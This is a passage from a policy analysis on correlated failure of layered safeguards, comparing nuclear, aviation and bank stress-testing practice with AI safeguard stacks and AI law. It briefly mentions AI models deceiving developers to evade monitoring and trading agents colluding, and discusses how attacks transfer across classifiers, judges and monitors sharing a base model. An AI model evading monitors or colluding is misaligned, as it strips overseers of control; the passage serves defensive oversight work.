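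The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extended the 30-day deadline so that more plants could finish finding the root cause before reporting. The NRC told plants not to take the change as permission to delay repairs. Plants report more urgent events by telephone within one, four or eight hours.

#### The broader criterion of 2000

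The 2000 rule also added a criterion that requires a report when a single cause could have prevented two or more trains or channels in different systems from performing their safety functions, even if the plant never assumed that they were independent. This covers events that the older criterion missed. In one example, the same fault stopped two valves in different systems from working, but the older criterion did not apply because both valves drew power from the same electrical division and so did not count as independent.

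The NRC had first proposed something wider, a duty to report any seriously degraded component whose problem might affect similar components. Plant operators objected that they would have to screen every component failure, and that the wording was vague. The NRC narrowed the proposal and excluded two kinds of event:

- failures from a shared dependency that is a natural or expected consequence of the approved plant design
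- failures from normal and expected wear

These exclusions cover, for example, a power supply failure that disables one train in each of two systems, when the approved design shows that both depend on it. They apply only to the new criterion, so a plant must still report under the older one if a single cause disables independent trains.

Copying the exclusion for shared dependencies into AI regulation would be risky. The NRC has already examined the plant's design, so it knows about the shared power supply and has accepted it, but usually nobody has approved a deployer's stack. If disclosure alone were enough to qualify for the exclusion, a retailer could declare that its two judges use the same base model and then never have to report their joint failures.

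#### What the reports revealed

The reports gave the NRC many joint failures to study. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) lists 1,327 common-cause events and 12,178 independent failures from 1980 to 1995, across eleven types of component. The common-cause events include partial failures, in which a component was only degraded or the shared cause was uncertain.

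| Component | Common-cause events | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Air-operated valves | 191 | 505 |
| Emergency diesel generators | 131 | 1,346 |
| Pumps | 280 | 3,507 |
| Batteries and chargers | 60 | 1,260 |

Air-operated valves had one common-cause event for every 2.6 independent failures, while batteries and chargers had one for every 21. Because the ratios differ this much, an engineer should not apply a ratio from one type of equipment to another. The ratios are not beta factors, since one event can involve several components.

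Maintenance was a major contributor. For example, staff at different plants lubricated circuit breakers too much, too little or too rarely, or set valve switches incorrectly. Many of the design-related events followed a modification, which suggested to the NRC that plants had not reviewed their changes rigorously enough. Human errors in following procedures caused few events, but those events tended to be more serious. At one plant, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency generators at once to run a chemistry test.

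Most of the joint failures were discovered before anyone needed the equipment. Typically, a routine inspection revealed a defect in one component, and staff then checked its counterpart and found the same defect. A deployer could do the same with little effort. If the retailer finds that its judge misses text in scanned images, it should immediately test whether its classifier does too.

Some plants had the same failure repeatedly, so their investigations or repairs had not worked. But across the industry, complete common-cause failures became steadily rarer. The NRC concluded that its existing rules were adequate and imposed no new ones. Reporting may not have caused the decline, because inspections, maintenance and risk analysis were also changing.

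#### Changes proposed in 2026

The reporting rule was last amended in 2007 and was unchanged as of mid-July 2026. On 1 July the NRC proposed a broad reform of reactor licensing and safety oversight (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). One proposal would change the rule on which plant modifications need NRC approval, letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that a modification increases risk no more than minimally (American Nuclear Society, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*). That could let some digital modifications go ahead without the review in which NRC staff examine common-cause failure. It would also give more weight to calculated risk, which the staff consider unreliable for hidden software defects.

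### Aviation: checking independence before multiplying

European aviation rules allow more use of probability. CS 25.1309, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification rule for large aeroplanes, requires a catastrophic system failure to be extremely improbable, meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

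Manufacturers often meet the numerical target by combining several failures in a fault tree. If two failures must both occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under EASA's guidance, the manufacturer should justify this multiplication with a common-cause analysis, which has three parts. In a zonal analysis, engineers look for equipment installed so close together that one fault could damage several systems. In a particular-risks analysis, they consider hazards such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. In a common-mode analysis, they look for mistakes and component failures that could make supposedly independent equipment fail together, including errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance.

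Consider the display of airspeed to two pilots, using invented figures. Suppose that it would be catastrophic for both displays to show the same wrong speed without warning. Each channel, from sensor to screen, does this once in 100,000 flight hours. For a one-hour flight, multiplication gives

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target. The engineers now check whether anything could make both channels wrong.

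| Source of the shared error | What could go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both channels use the same incorrect formula for converting air pressure into speed | Independent review of the requirements |
| Design | Both computers run the same faulty code | Different software, or a stricter development process |
| Manufacture | Both sensors come from one defective batch | Sensors from separate batches |
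| Maintenance | One mechanic miscalibrates both channels on the same shift | Different mechanics, or work on separate days |
| Component failure | One power supply distorts both readings | Separate power supplies |

If the shared power supply distorts both readings once in 10 million flight hours, the total probability is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the target. Making each channel ten times more reliable would hardly change that total. The design also fails the rule against single failures, so the manufacturer has to give each channel its own power supply or add another safeguard.

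EASA expects manufacturers to develop and check software more rigorously when an error would have worse consequences, but it does not expect them to calculate the probability of a software error. The NRC is similarly reluctant to estimate how often hidden defects occur, although EASA relies more on a disciplined development process and less on assuming that the process has failed.

Air France flight 447 shows how redundant sensors can fail together when they are identical. In 2009 ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's three airspeed probes, all of the same model, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control and all 228 people on board died.

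An AI deployer could work in the same order, examining each possible shared cause before multiplying any miss rates. But an aircraft manufacturer can demand design records from its suppliers, while the retailer may be unable to find out what text its vendors trained their models on. Without that information, the retailer would have no basis for multiplying the miss rates and would have to measure the joint rate instead.

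### Finance: one crisis for every bank

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator describes a severe but plausible crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank estimates its losses and how much capital it would have left at the worst point. The regulator checks the estimates and compares the remaining capital with a required minimum. For example, a bank with £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 14%. If it loses £6 billion in the scenario and its assets stay the same, the ratio falls to 8%. A bank that falls below the minimum may have to raise capital or reduce its lending.

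When a supervisor tests every bank against the same crisis at the same time, it does not have to estimate how closely the banks' losses are correlated. The Bank of England ran such a test in 2025 and published individual banks' results in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025).

Testing banks separately can miss how their reactions affect one another. If every bank sells the same bonds to raise cash, the price falls further and all of them lose more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes that firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even when supervisors manage the risks to each firm well. The Bank therefore also runs system-wide exercises, in which banks, investors and other firms work through the same scenario and the Bank studies how their responses interact. These exercises resemble testing an assembled stack of safeguards rather than each layer separately.

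#### The dispute over AI stress tests

In 2026 the Bank and Parliament's Treasury Committee disagreed over whether AI needed its own tests. The committee said the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter of 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, and described three strands of work:

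- The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes.
- It was adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of financial firms.
- It was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when the agents might herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

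The simulations might also show whether changing the agents' objectives would reduce herding. Breeden said financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

The letter shows that the Bank has not been inactive, but it leaves much of the committee's request unanswered. Breeden did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test, a date or a standard that firms would have to meet. But the committee may have underestimated how hard it is to design a scenario for such a test, because supervisors can base a recession scenario on past recessions but have no past crisis caused by AI agents to draw on.

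The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services they provide to financial firms. When Breeden wrote, the Treasury had designated none. The dispute concerns a shared cause of failure, because many banks could lose a service at once if they all depended on the same provider.

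#### What has happened since

The Bank's concern has grown since April. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 June that Breeden thought AI trading agents might need new regulation because they could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison. Days later, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was looking into ways to stop such trading in an emergency. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

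The Bank has made firmer plans for cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported on 28 November that the Bank's 2027 test of firms' operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities will practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once.

In October, the Bank was considering AI's effect on markets as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided, according to anonymous sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a shock to AI investments rather than a case of trading agents all making the same mistake.

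The committee has therefore got part of what it wanted. The 2027 test will cover attackers who use AI, but the Bank of England has not announced a test in which banks' own AI systems fail together. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives a reason for one, warning that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms.

### Applying these methods to AI

The main choice for an AI regulator is whether deployers should estimate how often their safeguards fail together, or assume joint failure and show that the damage would be limited. The retailer could do both, because the two methods suit different failures.

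Ordinary joint misses are common enough to count, so the retailer can run a few thousand known frauds through its stack and estimate how many get past every layer. It cannot estimate this way how often a faulty update will make its classifier and judge approve everything, because that may never have happened. For this failure, it would do better to follow the NRC and set the probability to 1.

Suppose both models approve every refund one night, and fraudsters submit 300 claims an hour for £450 each. The rule filter blocks only refunds above £500, so the retailer loses £135,000 an hour. It could add a control in the payment system that pauses all refunds once the hourly total exceeds the normal level by £20,000, until a person has investigated. The control uses no language model and runs after both models have made their decisions, so an update that breaks both of them should not disable it.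 This would limit the loss before the pause to about £20,000, even if the retailer doesn't know how correlated its models are.

Assuming failure also has drawbacks. A payment limit is easy to impose, but a hospital that had to assume every AI check on its prescriptions would fail might need so many pharmacists that the AI saved no work. The NRC limits this burden by requiring less analysis for less important systems, and an AI regulator would need to adjust its requirements in a similar way.

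#### Attackers who look for the trigger

The NRC's position mainly addresses accidental defects that an unusual event triggers. An attacker can search for the trigger and use it repeatedly, which makes a low estimated probability of failure less reassuring and strengthens the case for assuming failure.

But an attacker can also attack the backup. Reviewers following the NRC's position may assume that diverse parts of the system work as designed when a shared defect disables the others. The retailer cannot safely assume this, because fraudsters who discovered its new control could stay just below the limit and still take almost £480,000 a day. The retailer would also need a daily limit, and would have to let testers attack the backup along with everything else.

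Financial stress tests have a related weakness, because banks know roughly what kind of crisis the supervisor will describe. However, recessions do not adapt to banks' defences. Publishing the scenario for an AI stress test would help deployers prepare for it, but would also help attackers choose attacks it doesn't cover.

#### Models that change often

Nuclear and aviation regulators examine a particular design, which the operator can change only through a controlled process. AI models can change within days, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge, as when a service substituted an older model during Yang's experiment. A deployer in that position could not meet the NRC's condition that the tested system accurately represent the installed one.

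The NRC found that modifications caused many design-related joint failures, which suggests that frequent updates are themselves a hazard. A deployer could rerun a fixed set of joint tests after every change and prevent the provider from substituting models without notice, but it could not repeat a months-long safety review each time. Limits that do not depend on the model, such as the cap on payments, remain valid after an update unless the update gives the agent a way around them.

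#### Scarce records of failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had 15 years of compulsory reports when it reviewed common-cause failures, but its staff still consider the data on digital systems too limited for a best estimate. No comparable collection of reports exists for AI safeguards. Deployers may not notice when safeguards fail together, and companies that do notice have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

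AI deployers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot cause a thousand reactor emergencies to see which safety systems respond. The retailer can replay thousands of frauds through a copy of its stack overnight. Those tests can supply much of the missing data on how its layers respond to known problems, but they cannot show how often unknown problems arise in practice. A regulator would therefore still need reports of real joint failures, including those staff caught before harm occurred.

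## What AI law already requires, and of whom

AI laws in Europe and the United States already require some safeguard testing and incident reporting. Most of these duties fall on the companies that develop AI rather than those that assemble checks around it. The EU's AI Act has no provision on correlated failure or on attacks that transfer between layers of safeguards, but several of its articles are broad enough for a regulator to ask how the layers perform together.

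### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Handling refunds is not a listed purpose, so the requirements would probably not cover the retailer's refund agent, though they would cover a similar agent that screened the retailer's job applicants.

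The requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to faults inside the system and in its environment, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before selling it or putting it to use. The provider must also state in the instructions for deployers what level of robustness it tested and which known circumstances could reduce it.

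Although these articles apply to the "AI system", which suggests testing it as a whole, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets Article 15 as calling for separate tests of each component, whose results are then aggregated. This approach is safe only if the aggregate accounts for shared misses, which multiplying the components' miss rates would not do. A regulator that accepts component tests should therefore ask for each component's result on every test case, so that it can count the shared misses.

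The Omnibus left Article 15 unchanged but added another way to meet its cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act treats a system as meeting them if the system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, and satisfies certain conditions in that act. A regulator might then be unable to use Article 15 to demand transfer tests of deliberate attacks on such a system. It could still ask about faults and ordinary errors, because the change does not cover Article 15's robustness requirements.

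The AI Act's incident rule also requires providers to report serious incidents, but only those that lead to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A provider whose classifier and judge both stopped reading attachments would not have to report the failure under this rule if it caused no such harm. US nuclear plants must report some joint failures even when they harm nobody.

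### A ban that depends on whether safeguards work

One new provision comes closer to a test of all of a system's safeguards together. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. Under the amending articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also covers general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU)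 2024/1689)*.

Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, training to refuse requests, guardrails on prompts, content filters and abuse detection. Together they would form a stack. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

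A provider could not easily meet that standard by showing that each filter had passed its own test, because the system still produces the image if one reworded prompt gets past all of them. A regulator could reasonably ask for a test that attacks the whole system with all its filters in place. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and this one concerns just two kinds of material.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

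The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Providers of the most capable of these models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The testing duty concerns the model, and an attack on the bare model would reveal little about the classifier that a deployer later puts in front of it.

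The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives these providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Governance Handbook describes it as voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign agree to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and to evaluate whether the safeguards work as planned and whether anyone can circumvent or disable them. A signatory could test its safeguards by attacking them all together or one at a time, but only attacking them together would measure joint failure. The Code has no fines of its own, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

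### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards against them, including how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the methods, but the state can fine it for departing from its own framework. A developer whose framework promised to measure how often its safeguards fail together would therefore have a legal duty to do so.

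The California law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This requirement applies even if nobody was hurt, so it is closer to the nuclear rule than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is. However, it does not cover safeguards that fail together by accident.

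New York's RAISE Act also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

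The table gives the main dates, deadlines and fines for the EU, California and New York.

| Rules | Who must comply | Apply from | Incident report due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, with lighter duties for deployers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
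| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

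The state laws target the companies that develop the most advanced models. They do not require the retailer to test its refund stack, even if every layer runs on one of those models.

### What a regulator could ask for without new law

Several provisions of the AI Act could support a request for part of a joint test.

| Provision | Nearest wording | What a regulator could ask for | What is missing |
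|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, testing | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | The joint miss rate as one of the metrics | The provider chooses the metrics |
| Article 15(4), robustness | "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" | Evidence that the backup works when the main system fails | Redundancy is optional, and nothing requires it to be independent |
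| Article 15(5), attacks | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | A replay of successful attacks against the other layers | The duty applies only "where appropriate" |
| Article 14(5), human checks | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" | Proof that the second person does not see the first one's answer | It covers only some biometric identification |
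| Article 5(1a), banned images | safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material | An attack on the assembled stack | It covers only two kinds of material |

The request for evidence about backups is the easiest to defend. Providers don't have to use redundancy, but a provider that claims its system is robust because it has a backup ought to show that the same fault does not disable both the system and the backup. Article 14(5) comes nearest to requiring independent checks. Two people can still make the same mistake when they separately examine the same poor photograph, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often that happens. Police and border authorities may be exempt if EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

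Technical standards are another way to get providers to test for correlated failure. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. If the standard called for measuring a joint miss rate and running a transfer test, most providers would probably do both without any change to the Act. The standards are late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for amending the Act, so their drafters may still have time to add such tests.

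New law would be needed to impose a general duty to run transfer tests or measure correlation, to place any such duty on deployers, and to require reports of joint failures that have not yet caused harm. It would also be needed to cover stacks outside the high-risk categories, including the retailer's.

The idea of requiring independent safeguards is at least as old as the AI Act. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (February 2024), Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to recommend "multiple measures with independent failure mechanisms", to prevent a common cause from defeating several layers at once. NIST had requested comments under a presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The advice concerned voluntary guidance and did not explain the hard part, which is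 how a developer would show that its measures were independent.

### Who counts as the provider of a stack

The AI Act gives most duties to the provider. If the retailer buys a finished recruitment system with an agent, a classifier and an LLM judge, the supplier is the provider and must test it. The retailer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, appoint competent reviewers and monitor the system, but it has no duty to run its own attacks on the stack. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities.

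In this arrangement, nobody tests all the layers together. The supplier tests the classifier and the judge but has no contact with the retailer's reviewers. The retailer trains its reviewers but does not test them on the cases that the supplier's layers miss. If the reviewers tend to miss the same cases, neither company will find out from the tests it is required to run.

If the retailer rents a model from one company, buys a classifier from another and a judge from a third, and combines them into a system it uses under its own name, it counts as the provider as well as the deployer. This is because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop a system for their own use. The retailer would then have to meet Articles 9 and 15 for the whole stack, including layers whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

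A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system it has bought, meaning that it makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Replacing a weak judge with a better one might qualify. Deployers therefore have a reason not to improve a poor stack, since doing so could bring them the full duties of a provider. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a list of layer replacements that do not count as substantial if the deployer reruns a joint test afterwards.

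Supervision is divided similarly. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise the deployer unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. A national authority that suspects a fault in the supplier's layers can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A national authority investigating a joint failure in the recruitment system might therefore have power over only the human layers.

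### What suppliers would have to disclose

A deployer can count joint misses without knowing how its layers were made, but it needs more information to explain them or to predict whether the next update will affect several layers at once. If the retailer buys its classifier and its judge from the same supplier, both may run on one base model under different product names.

When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the AI Act requires the previous provider to tell the deployer about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. But the previous provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

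Suppliers of components must also agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. Tools published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. None of this information has to reach an ordinary deployer, which relies on the instructions for use. A regulator could conclude that the duty to describe circumstances that reduce robustness covers a base model shared by the agent and its judge. But a supplier could reply that sharing a model is a design choice, not a circumstance. An explicit rule would therefore be safer.

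A testing duty for deployers would need at least four matching duties for suppliers:

- to identify the base model and version behind each layer, and any other layer of the customer's that depends on it
- to give notice before changing the model, or at once if a fault forces a change
- to permit adversarial testing
- to return a verdict for each test case instead of an overall score

The fourth duty matters most because average scores do not show whether two layers miss the same frauds. If the suppliers of both layers test them on the same 1,000 frauds and report the verdict on each one, the retailer can count in minutes how many both layers missed.

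Suppliers could disclose the origin of their models in confidence to a regulator or an approved tester, who would tell the retailer only whether two of its layers share a base model. Confidential disclosure would respond to two reasonable concerns. Suppliers will object that the origin is a trade secret, and they may add that publishing it would show attackers which products the same trick might defeat. Ghanem and Al-Bander's method gives suppliers an incentive to disclose, because an audit scores at most 1 out of 3 for the independence of its components if a supplier withholds a model's origin.

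### Small deployers and shared tests

A shop with ten staff cannot hire a team to attack its AI safeguards. The Omnibus extends some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies, including simplified technical documentation, to slightly larger ones. Providers may also scale their quality management effort to their size, but they may not reduce the level of protection. For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A shop with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, rather than the fixed sum of €15 million.

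Shared testing would reduce the cost further. Suppose 200 small shops use the same refund package, with the same classifier, judge and rules. If each paid £20,000 for a joint test, they would spend £4 million in total. If the supplier instead paid for one £20,000 test and each shop spent £500 checking its own settings and reviewers, the total would be £120,000. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large whenever many customers use identical layers.

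The supplier's test covers only the configuration it tried. A shop may have raised the refund limit, turned off a filter that annoyed its customers or put someone inexperienced in charge of approvals. Each shop would run a small set of known frauds through its live settings and record how its reviewer handled any that got through to them. A shop that replaced a layer would need a new joint test.

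Shared testing also means that if the supplier's testers overlook an attack, all 200 shops are exposed at once, and a fraudster who finds it can rob each of them. The supplier should therefore face a stricter test than any one customer would, with the attacks carried out by people it does not employ.

### Who should run the test

A supplier that tests its own layers has a commercial reason to find few problems. Hiring an outside firm helps, but an auditor that relies on the same AI model as the supplier may miss the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

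| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | What the evidence can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | No tampering; the system's own account is the only record |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | Changes made by the audited agent |
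| 2 | A separate firm paid by the audited company | At most a cloud host | Later changes by the operator or provider |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component | Records that the provider invented from the start |

The whole audit receives the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 0 if it runs the audited company's model on the company's own account of events.

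Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. In their example, an AI agent checks invoices, and an internal team audits it with a second agent from the same model family. The result depends on three assumptions:

- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
- Of those misses, 90% have a cause that affects both agents.
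- The internal team reports 60% of the faults that its agent catches.

The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults the first missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. For half the fault types in the example, the figure is zero whatever the first two percentages are, because an operator could have rewritten the logs the audit relies on.

The 5.9% comes from a model, and nobody has measured it. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the shared proportion from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves, so it does not predict how a real audit department would perform.

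The comparisons between arrangements are more useful. An external firm that uses the audited company's model family and keeps records that reveal tampering detects 8.9% of faults of the hardest type. An internal team that uses different models and even better protected records detects 51.6%. Under a more cautious assumption about how different those models are, the internal team detects 30.6%, still more than three times the external firm's rate. On these assumptions, a retailer with limited money should change the tools its auditors use before it moves the audit to an external firm.

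The same figures reveal a problem with counting only the weakest grade. The internal team's audit gets a 1 overall because of who employs the team. An audit with a 2 on every scale gets a 2, yet detects only 45.8% of the hardest type of fault under the original assumptions. A law that required grade 2 would accept this audit and reject the internal team's better one. Averaging the grades would be worse, since it overstated the protection in 92% of the possible combinations, compared with 27% for the weakest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing all three grades, and regard their suggested minimum grades as placeholders until somebody runs experiments.

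Existing laws mostly address who controls the auditor. The AI Act lets some providers assess their own high-risk systems and requires others to use an approved outside body, but it has no rule on whether the assessor's tools share a model with the system. It requires automatic logs but does not require protecting them against tampering. New York City's Local Law 144, which has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, has the same gap. Ghanem and Al-Bander think that adding the other two scales to it would take only a modest drafting change.

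Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* that would suit the Illinois audits. They warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole system. They recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For a stack, a lapse rule could mean an automatic retest whenever a supplier replaces a model.

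They also propose four levels of assurance but consider the two highest not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Until that is possible, a regulator that receives a joint test would have to verify part of it directly, for example by choosing some of the test cases and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

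## Thresholds, reports and repairs

Once a regulator trusts a joint test, it still has to decide which results require action. It could set a threshold on how strongly the layers' misses correlate, how far joint misses exceed the number expected if the layers failed independently, how many attacks transfer between layers, or how much harm gets through. The choice matters because deployers will work to improve whichever number triggers a duty, and some of these numbers can improve while the stack gets worse.

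### What to set a threshold on

Suppose the regulator caps phi at 0.5. The retailer's classifier and LLM judge each miss 10 of 100 frauds and share 5 of those misses, so they pass with a phi of 0.44. The table shows what happens if the retailer then changes the classifier without affecting the 5 shared misses.

| Classifier | Frauds it misses | Joint misses | Phi | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
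| As first tested | 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 5.0 |
| Improved to catch 4 more frauds | 6 | 5 | 0.62 | 8.3 |
| Weakened to miss 20 more frauds | 30 | 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

The improved classifier fails the test, and the weakened one passes by a wider margin than the original. A cap on the ratio of observed to predicted joint misses has the same fault. This can also happen with real layers, as it did when Yang added rules that caught only actions the judges already stopped.

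Whether a pair of safeguards meets a cap on phi also depends on how testers adjust for the difficulty of requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, phi was at least 0.49 for all 15 pairs that excluded the guard model, but 0.002 to 0.268 after they adjusted for the difficulty of each request. All 15 pairs would fail a cap of 0.3 before the adjustment and pass after it.

Transfer rates are easy to dilute. If 60 of the 100 attacks that beat the classifier also beat the judge, the transfer rate is 60%. The retailer could lower it to 30% by adding 100 crude attacks that beat only the classifier. A low rate also does not show that an attacker who works on both layers at once will fail.

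The joint miss rate measures what the regulator cares about more directly, but it treats a £20 fraud and a deleted customer database as equal. Weighting by harm corrects this:

expected loss per attempt = sum over all types of (share of attempts × joint miss rate × loss per miss)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 harmful attempts against the retailer, using invented figures.

| Type of attempt | Number | Joint miss rate | Loss per miss | Expected loss |
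|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story | 800 | 0.5% | £100 | £400 |
| Forged receipt | 199 | 2% | £450 | £1,791 |
| Command to delete customer records | 1 | 1% | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |

The deletion command accounts for about 0.1% of the expected joint misses but 90% of the expected loss. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a related failure budget for a single AI system. The regulator sets a maximum failure rate and divides it among the conditions the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. In the paper's example, a car's emergency braking camera, those conditions are glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The method covers accidental failures and excludes attacks.

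Deployers can manipulate a weighted joint miss rate as well, mainly by choosing easy cases. If 20 of 1,000 sophisticated frauds get past every layer, the rate is 2%. Adding 9,000 clumsy frauds that the stack always catches lowers it to 0.2%. A deployer could also give a low weight to harms that fall on other people, or block so many customers that few frauds get through.

The regulator can curb these tactics by specifying the types of harm, the minimum number of cases for each type and the maximum false alarm rate. It should also set a separate limit for each type, so that a good result on clumsy fraud cannot offset a bad one on deletions. With those precautions, the joint miss rate for each type of harm is the best trigger. Phi and transfer rates are more useful afterwards, when the deployer looks for the cause.

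No calculation can determine how high the limit on dependence should be. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They want a public authority to announce the limit on dependence before anyone tests the system. Ghanem also regards the acceptable level of dependence as a policy decision, but leaves it to the person accountable for the system. For a legal duty, a public authority is the better choice because the deployer would benefit from a lenient limit.

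### How many cases a test needs

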